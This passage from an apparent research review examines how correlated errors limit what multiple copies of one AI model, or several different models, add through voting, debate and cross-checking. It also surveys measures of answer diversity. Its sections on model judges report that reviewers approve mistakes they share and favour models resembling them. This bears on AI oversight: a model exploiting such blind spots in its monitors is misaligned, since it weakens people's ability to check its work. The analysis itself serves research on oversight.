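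David Lazer and Allan Friedman had earlier found that communities on such landscapes did better at first and worse in the long run when their members often copied successful neighbours. Generic AI advice had a similar effect. In one version, the AI shared four of the 20 choices made by one of the ten most successful scientists. The community improved quickly, but its members' approaches became alike sooner than without the AI, and the community settled on a mediocre solution.

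In another version, the AI tested all 16 combinations of the same four choices and recommended the best one for the scientist consulting it. This worked well when scientists consulted the AI occasionally, but when they consulted it often, the community again settled too early. At that higher rate, communities did better when only half the scientists had access to the AI than when all or none did.

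Some of this loss comes from wasted turns rather than sameness. When O'Brien and colleagues had consultation replace a scientist's own exploration, a scientist who received no useful suggestion also lost the chance to explore in that round. The result also depends on the problem. When each choice depended on ten others instead of five, consulting the personalised AI often helped.

A group can preserve variety even if all its members follow the same rule for copying one another. Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, found that groups whose members adopt a randomly chosen solution better than their own can outperform groups whose members always adopt the best one they know of.

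### What publication records can show

Most large studies of real science find that diversity among researchers is associated with more novel or more highly cited work. However, these studies are observational, and none of the three best-known studies measures differences in how researchers think.

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues analysed 17.9 million papers and measured how unusual each paper's combinations of cited journals were. About 9 per cent of papers that drew mainly on conventional combinations but included some unusual ones were among the 5 per cent most cited, nearly twice the normal rate. Teams were also 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to introduce unusual combinations. However, the study measured the variety of sources rather than the diversity of researchers. When Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans repeated the analysis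 in 2014, they found that differences between disciplines and the influence of a few prominent journals confounded the result.

Bas Hofstra and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied about 1.2 million people who received doctorates in the United States between 1977 and 2015. They searched the dissertations for pairs of concepts that nobody had linked before. Students whose gender or race was under-represented in their field introduced new links at a higher rate, but other researchers took up those links less often. The authors interpret the lower uptake as a sign that this work is undervalued. Differences in topic could also partly explain it, because a new link in a small speciality has fewer potential users. Students who completed a doctorate despite greater obstacles may also have been unusual in other ways.

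*The Preeminence of Ethnic Diversity in Scientific Collaboration* (2018), by Bedoor AlShebli, Talal Rahwan and Wei Lee Woon, comes closest to comparing diverse and uniform teams. It covers more than nine million papers and six million scientists, and compares diversity in ethnicity, discipline, gender, affiliation and career length. Ethnic diversity, which the authors inferred from names, had the strongest association with citations over five years. Among papers matched on other recorded characteristics, those with more ethnically diverse authors had 10.63 per cent more citations. For individual scientists with more ethnically diverse collaborators, the figure was 47.67 per cent.

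Matching cannot remove differences that the database does not record. Strong laboratories attract applicants from many countries, and an international team has colleagues in more places who may cite its work. If differences in method explained the advantage, the mix of disciplines should also matter at least as much as ethnicity, unless disciplines are a poor guide to method. The study is good evidence that diverse teams receive more citations, but much weaker evidence that they make more discoveries because their members think differently.

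### Same perspective, different methods

None of these demographic findings applies directly to copies of an AI model, which have no ethnicity or upbringing to vary. In people, these traits are at best a proxy for differences in knowledge and method, and Hong and Page warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. They suggest that firms might hire people who represent problems in similar ways but search for solutions differently, because they would understand each other's results. Copies of one model assigned different methods come close to this arrangement.

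Assigning different methods to copies of a model has two limits. First, it can't supply a method that the model would never think of and that nobody gives it. Second, the copies would still judge what they found with the same research taste. On the ring and the landscapes, every scientist can see whether a new solution is better than the old one. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that models of collective problem-solving have, more generally, assumed that scientists with the same evidence agree on the value of each approach. Real researchers often disagree about this, so one may pursue a result that another has dismissed.

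## How many independent opinions do copies of one model give?

How much another copy adds to a vote depends on the correlation between the copies' errors, ρ, which researchers have to measure. Bertalanič and Fortuna have made the most extensive measurements for copies of a single model. They named their study after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 work showed that each person pulls less hard on a rope as more people join.

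Teams of 1 to 30 copies answered three sets of questions. MMLU-Hard has 724 four-choice questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level four-choice science questions, and GSM-Hard has 1,017 word problems with numerical answers. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights.

Each copy first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read the other copies' latest answers before each revision. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer, formatted like a colleague's message. In the noise condition, it read answers to unrelated questions. The first-round answers were the no-contact condition.

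Bertalanič and Fortuna summarize each condition with the law

ρ = cN<sup>−β</sup>,

where N is the number of copies, c sets the level of the correlation and β sets how fast it falls as the team grows. The effective number of copies has a ceiling of 1/c if β is 0, grows ever more slowly if β is between 0 and 1, and grows in proportion to N if β is 1 or more.

### Thirty copies, one or two answers

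Before copies had any contact with each other, two of them gave the same answer about 97 per cent of the time on MMLU-Hard and 51 per cent of the time on GSM-Hard. To measure variety across a whole team, Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated how many equally common answers would have the same variety as the team's actual answers. This number is 1 if all the copies agree and 2 if they split evenly between two answers. The averages for teams of 30 after the last round were as follows.

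| Questions | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

Under debate, β was close to 0 on all three sets, and the fitted ceilings were about 1.2, 1.2 and 1.8. A team of any size can give at most four different answers to a four-choice question, so only the height of the ceiling is informative for those questions. The GSM-Hard result is more informative because thirty copies could have given thirty different numbers. Without messages from other copies, β was about 0.25 and variety was still growing slowly at 30 copies, but debate stopped that growth.

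### Different answers, same failures

Most of the variety in the six answers on GSM-Hard comes from different wrong numbers, so they are not six independent opinions. Ten copies that give ten different wrong answers vary as much as possible, but all ten have failed together. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured the correlation of correctness, which is the ρ that matters for shared mistakes. On GSM-Hard it was 0.69 with self-correction and 0.91 with debate, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.4 and 1.1 independent workers, respectively. On this measure, β was close to 0 in every condition.

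The correct answer can win a vote more easily when the wrong answers are scattered. This did not help in the first round on GSM-Hard, where a single copy was right only about 10 per cent of the time and voting was no more accurate with 30 copies than with two.

A small trial with 30 programming problems showed the same difference. Ten copies that revised their own code produced the equivalent of 3.7 different programs, even after the researchers removed differences in layout and comments. The programs differed in variable names and structure, but they mostly passed and failed the same tests, giving the equivalent of only 1.2 different outcomes.

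### Are separate samples independent?

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured correctness correlations of 0.96 on MMLU-Hard and 0.92 on GPQA Diamond among copies that had not communicated. Yet they write that independent sampling has a correlation (ρ) of zero "by construction", which would make thirty separate copies worth thirty opinions.

The two statements use different meanings of independence. As in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, copies can be independent on any one question and still be correlated across many. Someone relying on a vote usually doesn't know whether the question is easy or hard, so the correlation across questions is what matters. At a correlation of 0.96, thirty copies that never talk to each other give barely more than one independent opinion.

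Bertalanič and Fortuna adjusted for how often copies had answered each question correctly in the first round, to separate the effect of conversation from that of difficulty. On MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after noise. They interpret this remainder as dependence within a question, including social influence. Influence between copies cannot explain the 0.33, because the self-correcting copies never saw each other's answers. Revision more likely made some questions easier or harder for all the copies, which probably also explains part of the 0.74 after debate.

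### Why conversation makes copies more alike

Suppose 25 of 30 copies choose one answer and five choose others. In a debate, each of the five reads 25 messages in favour of the majority answer, and each message has some chance of making it switch. Any copy that switches adds another message for the majority in the next round.

In a simplified model of this process, each message from the majority converts a dissenting copy with probability q. If each copy reads k messages per round for r rounds, the share of pairs that still disagree is multiplied by about (1 − q)<sup>kr</sup>. If half the pairs disagree at first and q is 0.05, reading four messages in each of three rounds raises agreement from 50 to 73 per cent, as does reading two messages in each of six rounds. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, both arrangements led to agreement of between 66 and 69 per cent. Limiting how many other copies a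 copy hears from in each round therefore slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it.

Much of this movement was towards the truth. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, wrong copies switched to a correct majority's answer 79 per cent of the time, while correct copies switched to a wrong majority's answer 24 per cent of the time. But debate improved accuracy no more than self-correction did. With thirty copies, accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 10 per cent to 26 per cent with debate and 28 per cent with self-correction, so the gain came from trying again rather than from interacting with the other copies. Debate also produced more unanimous mistakes, which no voting rule can correct. On GPQA Diamond, all thirty copies settled on the same wrong answer for 48 per cent of questions after debate, compared with 11 per cent in the noise condition.

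*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) helps to explain why discussion adds so little. It examines 1,811 cases in which an agent was wrong and would not have corrected itself alone. None of the other agents had the right answer in 49 per cent of these cases, and most of them had it in only 11 per cent. When the researchers controlled what the three other agents said, accuracy was 5.6 per cent if none of them was right, 14 per cent if one was, 61 per cent if two were and 89 per cent if all three were. One correct agent was seldom enough, and a group of copies with a shared blind spot may not include any.

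Agents do not always weigh their colleagues' arguments before changing their answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) interrupted agents right after they had read their colleagues' messages, before they had done any reasoning of their own. The agents often already gave the answer they would have switched to after the debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent had given it, which is when the team most needed them to keep it.

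### Teams of three models

Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran debates in mixed teams, with equal numbers of agents from Qwen, Llama and Ministral models of similar size. They conclude that, of the changes they tested, only mixing models raised the ceiling under debate. The fitted ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.9 answers on MMLU-Hard, from 1.7 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA Diamond.

The observed gains were smaller. Mixed teams of thirty gave the equivalent of 1.34, 2.25 and 1.27 answers on the three sets, compared with 1.12, 1.79 and 1.15 for Qwen alone. The law also fitted mixed teams less well. When the researchers used small teams to predict the variety in larger ones, the average error was 27 per cent for mixed teams and 5.5 per cent for Qwen.

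The choice of Qwen for comparison matters too, because its copies were unusually alike. Thirty copies of Ministral gave the equivalent of 1.39, 2.45 and 1.56 answers after debate, slightly more varied than the mixed teams on all three sets. The comparison is inexact because the mixed teams answered a smaller sample of questions, but some of the apparent benefit of mixing may come from replacing copies of the most uniform model. The mixed team was also less accurate on MMLU-Hard, where it was right 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.9 per cent for the Qwen team.

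### Stronger models and longer tasks

These experiments left little room for the copies' reasoning to differ. The copies were instructed to answer before reasoning, and the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words, was fairly low at 0.4. The copies had no tools, and every question had one right answer. Most of the models had between 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

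Copies of the few stronger models in the study agreed even more. Qwen2.5-32B had a lower ceiling under debate than its smaller relative on all three sets. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, was right 87 per cent of the time alone on MMLU-Hard, and five debating copies gave the equivalent of only 1.02 independent answers. But copies also agree when they are right. Two independent workers with 87 per cent accuracy would agree on at least 76 per cent of questions. Greater agreement among stronger models therefore does not by itself show that they share more of their mistakes.

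*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation of correctness directly in more capable models. GPT-5 with web search was run 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tools. The correlation was 0.77 on the easiest level, 0.75 on the middle level and 0.63 on the hardest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, it was 0.50. The 64 runs of GPT-5 were therefore equivalent to between about 1.3 and 2 independent runs. On FRAMES, the correlation was 0.69 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten different models acting as judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

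Mustahsan and colleagues welcome a high correlation because it makes a single run a reliable guide to what the model can do. For a laboratory that wants a second opinion, it means that another run adds little. The researchers counted any run longer than two minutes as wrong, so their figures include failures unrelated to judgement, and a question that always takes too long would look like a shared mistake. The results also show no clear trend as models improve. GPT-5 had a higher correlation than the older GPT-4o at every level of GAIA, but a lower one on FRAMES.

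Long reasoning seems to make a model's remaining mistakes less alike across runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini at least 30 times on each question and divided their errors into a part common to all the runs and a part that varied between them. The varying part made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were similarly accurate. On the multiple-choice tests, however, each run also had different worked examples in its context, so not all the variation came from random sampling.

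Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from up to 32 runs of o4-mini on GPQA. As the theory predicts, the part of the error that varied between runs fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, and the part common to all runs did not change. A laboratory may therefore gain more from pooling long pieces of reasoning than the experiments with quick answers suggest, but the common error still limits the gain. Pooling is harder when an agent acts in the world, because the agent often cannot undo its actions and start again.

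### What repeated attempts can reach

When somebody can recognise a correct answer, the benefit of more attempts depends on how the chance of success varies between questions. Work on repeated sampling in 2024 showed that coverage, the share of questions answered correctly at least once, can keep rising over many attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that coverage can approach 100 per cent on some hard mathematics and programming tasks.

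The speed of the rise depends on the questions that a model almost never gets right. If p is the chance of success on a question, the expected share of questions still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that when the distribution of p follows a power law near zero, this share eventually falls in proportion to k<sup>−α</sup>, where a smaller α means more questions with very low chances. Halving the unsolved share then takes four times as many attempts if α is 0.5, and about ten times as many if α is 0.3.

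*Bank-World* (2026) tests how well agents carry out banking work. Three models each attempted 25 tasks eight times in the same setting.

| Model | Tasks never completed | Tasks completed in some attempts | Tasks completed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 |

Opus was the most consistent model, but it completed the fewest tasks at least once (17 of 25, compared with 19 for Gemini and 20 for Grok). A laboratory that could check the results would have completed more tasks by running Grok repeatedly, even though Opus was more likely to succeed twice in a row on a given task. With only 25 tasks, the differences in the number completed could easily be due to chance.

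Eight failures do not prove that a task is a blind spot, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time. Random sampling can also miss answers that the same model reaches in another way. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) examined mathematics and other reasoning questions that four open models, with 3 to 12 billion weights, had failed in six randomly sampled attempts. Six runs of a non-random procedure, using the same amount of computing power, solved 10 to 29 per cent of them, depending on the model and the test. The weights had not changed, so those failures were partly due to how the researchers had sampled the answers.

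## Do different models make the same mistakes, and more so as they improve?

A second copy of a model adds little to a vote because it usually fails on the same questions. A model with different weights can add more. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an error correlation (ρ) of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a few assumptions). The correlation was 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models.

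By the formula for the effective number of copies, with Chen's correlations, two opinions from the same model are worth 1.11 independent ones, and two from different models are worth 1.41. A second model therefore adds nearly four times as much as a second copy, but less than half as much as an independent opinion would. Adding more models soon stops helping. On the Fermi problems, 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

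### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It used published answers from 349 models on HuggingFace, a site that hosts open models, and 71 on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes commercial ones. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models had chosen the same wrong answer.

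On Helm, where every question has four options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Every HuggingFace pair and 97.5 per cent of Helm pairs matched more often than chance.

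Kim and colleagues then used a regression to separate the influences on these rates. On HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Many of those models are adapted from a few base models, so models with the same architecture may also share starting weights. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. If two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 13.5 points more agreement on Helm and 5 points more on HuggingFace.

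Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore help less than it seems, because most of the gain comes from using any different model, even one from the same family. Chen found correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test. On the Fermi problems, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

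Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because a human rating that is too generous or too harsh makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

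Shared errors can also show how models are related. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and grouped them by how often their wrong answers matched. The family tree broadly separated commercial models from open ones, and it kept Anthropic's models together and most of Meta's Llama models together. Even the least similar pair matched more often than chance would explain, but the typical excess was modest. The median score was 13 standard deviations above chance, but because each pair had about 4,600 questions that both models got wrong, this amounts to only about six percentage points of extra agreement.

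### A measure of similarity that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for this with a measure called κ<sub>p</sub>:

κ<sub>p</sub> = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>).

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement, the chance that the two models choose the same option on a question. The measure uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so it also reflects the models' confidence. The expected agreement, c<sub>exp</sub>, is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. κ<sub>p</sub> is 0 when the observed agreement equals the expected agreement, and 1 when the models agree completely.

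Suppose two models answer 100 four-choice questions and each gets 70 right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on about 49 questions and both wrong on about nine, and they would choose the same wrong option on about three of those nine. They would agree on 52 questions in total, so their expected agreement is 0.52. Now suppose they are actually both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20, and give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20. Their observed agreement is 0.72, and their κ<sub>p</sub> is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. It would be 0.58 if they gave the same wrong answer on all 20, and 0.17 if they never did.

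Goel and colleagues divided 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models had a higher κ<sub>p</sub> on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. On MMLU-Pro, κ<sub>p</sub> rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects.

As models improve, they can fail together less often even if their errors become more correlated. If two models are each wrong on 40 per cent of questions and their error correlation is 0.3, both fail on about 23 per cent. If better versions are each wrong on 10 per cent and the correlation rises to 0.5, both fail on only 5.5 per cent. If the correlation had stayed at 0.3, both would fail on 3.7 per cent.

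### Could better models only appear more alike?

Faulty answer keys can produce the same trend even when models share no weakness. Suppose 2 per cent of the questions in a four-choice test have a wrong answer marked as correct, and two models otherwise make independent, random mistakes. If each model knows 60 per cent of the answers, they will give the same answer to about 35 per cent of the questions on which both are marked wrong, close to the one third expected by chance. If each knows 95 per cent, that figure rises to about 87 per cent, because on most of those questions both models gave the correct answer and the key was wrong.

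Bradley found that all 37 models failed on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and six of the seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct answer. He considers such cases exceptional. On the other questions that every model failed, the models agreed more than chance would predict but often chose different answers.

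Models choose some wrong answers more often than others. When good models make mistakes, they may choose a nearly right option more often than weak models, which are more likely to guess. A model may also strongly favour one option even without the information needed to answer. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each without the accompanying passages, and on three of them it chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Kim, Goel and Bradley all compare models with a baseline that treats wrong options as equally likely, so agreement on a commonly chosen wrong option counts as similarity between the models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that their measure does not account for differences in question difficulty.

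Difficulty can have a large effect on κ<sub>p</sub>. Two models with the accuracies in the earlier example of easy and hard questions would have a κ<sub>p</sub> of 0.32 even if they shared nothing except which questions they found hard. Goel and colleagues checked for this by sorting questions by how many models had answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same at each level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. But the check averages over weak and strong models, so it doesn't show whether similarity still rises with accuracy when the questions are equally hard.

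Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, ran a more demanding test on the Helm and HuggingFace data. Nikhil Garg had also worked on Kim's study. They predicted each model's answers from its ability and the difficulty of each question, then checked how much correlation remained after accounting for those predictions. They estimated difficulty separately for every answer option, so their baseline could also account for tempting wrong answers and, to some extent, faulty answer keys. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

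This does not prove that the models err independently, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own failures. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the affected questions look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, but correlation appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the HuggingFace models do share some mistakes because of their origins, since the models still fall into groups that match their developers and base models better than they match their strengths in particular subjects. They consider the matter undecided for Helm.

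If a laboratory wants a second model to catch mistakes, the total correlation between the models' errors matters, whether it comes from hard problems or shared blind spots. The same is true of copies. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Different training might remove a blind spot that comes from similar training, but even a varied group of people might fail on a problem that is hard for everyone.

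The available figures make it hard to tell whether models' errors are more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters on a different set of questions. A surprising outcome also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a high correlation does not by itself show that the models reason alike.

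### Tests on newer models

Hossain and colleagues tested more recent models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a standard test of such judges, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was only 0.07. Part of that gap arises because a difference in error rates limits how high the correlation can be. If one judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.40, even if the second makes every mistake the first makes.

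A second set of questions, PKU-SafeRLHF, is more informative because the leading models were hardly more accurate on it than the open ones. The open judges had an error correlation of 0.29, and the Gemini judges were close to that at 0.32. Judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families had a correlation 0.29 higher than the open judges. Faulty labels make accurate judges appear to share mistakes, so they cannot easily explain a gap between groups of similar accuracy. Something else about the GPT, Claude and Grok models may be responsible, but the experiment did not identify it.

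Even among commercial models, the correlation varies between pairs. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared answers to 500 practical calculation problems and found correlations of only about 0.38 to 0.54 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and most of the other models.

Chen examined a much wider group of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Given the correlations between pairs of models, a standard statistical model predicted that they would all fail on only about 2 per cent. No method of choosing among the models' answers can solve a problem that all of them got wrong. Some of the 17 problems may have faulty answer keys, and with so few cases the true rate is uncertain.

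Multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures. Among 130 science questions from GPQA Diamond, Chen found none that all 52 of the models he could compare got wrong. When the options were removed from the same set of questions, every model failed the same 10 of the 79 that could be fully graded, or 12.7 per cent. With four options, at least one model in a large group will usually pick the right one, if only by luck. Research problems rarely come with options, so the free-response figure is probably the better guide. However, a panel of five language models graded the answers, and they may have shared some errors too.

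None of these tests follows successive generations of models on questions with verified answers. The better models in each sample do tend to fail together more often, with exceptions such as the Gemini judges on PKU-SafeRLHF. It is still unclear how much of this comes from a growing shared bias and how much from hard or faulty questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that could help separate the two. For each question, the baseline uses how often the other models choose the same wrong answer to estimate how often a given pair would. But like Jo's baseline, it would treat a mistake common to all models as a property of the question.

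### Why separately trained models err alike

Overlapping training data is the most obvious candidate explanation, since developers draw on much of the same public text. Goel and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from Falcon, a family that includes both a transformer (the usual design for language models) and a model with a different design, Mamba. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, these two had a κ<sub>p</sub> of 0.062. Falcon's transformer had a κ<sub>p</sub> of 0.042 with a similar Llama transformer and 0.024 with one from Mistral. Models with a common origin were slightly more alike than models with a common design, which suggests that data matters more than architecture. But all these values are small and come from very few models.

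Similar post-training may matter more. After instruction tuning, the κ<sub>p</sub> between Falcon's transformer and the Llama and Mistral transformers rose to 0.17 and 0.16, higher than the 0.11 between the two Falcon models. In the larger sample, similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among untuned ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar sets of instructions and answers, but they did not compare those sets.

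Models can also inherit mistakes through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Some pairs are so alike that a hidden connection seems likely. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of expert services, cites work by Kuai and colleagues that traces shared behaviour across model families to common training text, distillation and similar post-training. Goel's comparison left out pairs from the same developer, partly to avoid distillation, but this doesn't remove the effect when one company trains on another's outputs.

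These explanations are hard to separate because nearly all the evidence comes from models that companies had already built. Testing them properly would require training otherwise similar models with different data or different post-training and measuring the change in shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues note that nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

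### Checking another model's work

Suppose an author and a reviewer each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, and the reviewer checks the author's work by solving the problem again. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will also be wrong on 20 per cent of the questions the author got wrong. With an error correlation of ρ, the share becomes 0.2 + 0.8ρ. Chen's figures give a share of 54 per cent if the reviewer is a different model and 84 per cent if it is another copy of the author. When both are wrong, different answers warn of a problem, but if the answers match, the reviewer approves the mistake.

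Kim and colleagues measured how shared mistakes affect marking by using one model's answers as the key for all the others. This model, the judge, overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. The overrating was often greater for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked them down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

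In Goel's experiment, judges generally gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Nine judges decided whether written answers from 39 models were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41 per cent, against 51 per cent for the Llama model). After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Clearer criteria may not remove this favouritism. According to *Three Ceilings*, Pombal and colleagues found in 2026 that judges still favoured their own work when they had an objective list of requirements to check, and that panels of judges reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

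Differences between models can also help when one trains another. Goel and colleagues trained small models on the correct answers to 15 language tasks, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for the small models. Some knowledge passed from the small models to the larger ones. The small model got some test questions right that the larger model got wrong even when trained on correct answers. After learning from the small model's labels, the larger model answered 42 per cent of these correctly, compared with about 12 per cent of the questions that both had got wrong.

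The gains were larger when the two models were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. This weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy between the models. Similarity varied mostly from task to task, and on any one task the 12 pairs of models were about equally alike. The experiment therefore shows that this training worked better on tasks where the models differed more, but it provides little evidence on whether a laboratory would gain by choosing a less similar teacher for a particular task.

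## How narrow are language models' answers when many answers would do?

A request for a story, a company name or a research proposal has many acceptable answers, and copies of a model can all respond well while covering few of them. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) prints five answers GPT-4o gave when asked for the best car to buy in 2023. All five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people from the researchers' own institution answered the same question and named eight different cars.

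Zhang and colleagues point out that any one of those people would probably name the same car if asked again. So the comparison doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than a person does. But a laboratory would run many copies in place of many people, so the variety in the copies' answers should be compared with the variety among different people.

### Counting ideas

The most direct way to measure semantic diversity, which is how much a set of texts differs in meaning and not only in wording, is to sort the texts by idea and count. Suppose ten copies each propose a way to make training cheaper. Seven propose idea A, and the other three propose B, C and D. That makes four distinct ideas, but the mix is very uneven. The effective number of ideas allows for this. It is

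exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>),

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers that contain idea i, and the quantity in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the mix. Idea A contributes −0.7 ln 0.7, or 0.25, and each of the others contributes −0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.23. The entropy is 0.94 and the effective number is e<sup>0.94</sup>, or about 2.6. It would be 4 if the ideas were equally common.

Very different mixes of answers can have nearly the same effective number. If two ideas each get half the answers, the effective number is exactly 2. If one idea gets 87 per cent and thirteen others get 1 per cent each, it is about 2.1. A laboratory searching for ideas would much prefer the second mix. The first would yield at most two ideas however many copies were used, while a hundred copies would turn up about nine of the second mix's fourteen ideas and a thousand would almost certainly find them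 all.

Measuring variety also requires a rule for when two answers contain the same idea. Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names is still the same story. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. To sort a batch, the software compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. One of the benchmark's two scores is the number of groups among ten answers. This score gives a rare idea as much weight as a common one. It also depends on the classifier, which agreed with the human labels on only 79 per cent of the remaining 100 pairs according to the paper's main text, and 71 per cent according to its appendix.

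Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced to measure how unsure a model is, also relies on sorting. The software samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy of the model's probabilities over the groups. Two-way implication is a strict test. "Time is a river that never turns back" implies "Time is a river", but the second doesn't imply the first, so they would fall into separate groups. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that all-or-nothing groups cannot represent answers that are related but not equivalent. Automatic sorting is also imperfect. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), three methods agreed with a human rater on roughly 80 to 90 per cent of pairs.

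### Scoring similarity

Most large studies use embeddings instead of sorting. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that defines a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. Texts with similar content have similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, and researchers average it over all pairs of answers. This takes little enough computation to use on millions of texts. But the score also rises when two texts share a topic, a length or a style, and the average can be the same for a set of mild rephrasings as for a set with one dominant idea and a few quite different exceptions.

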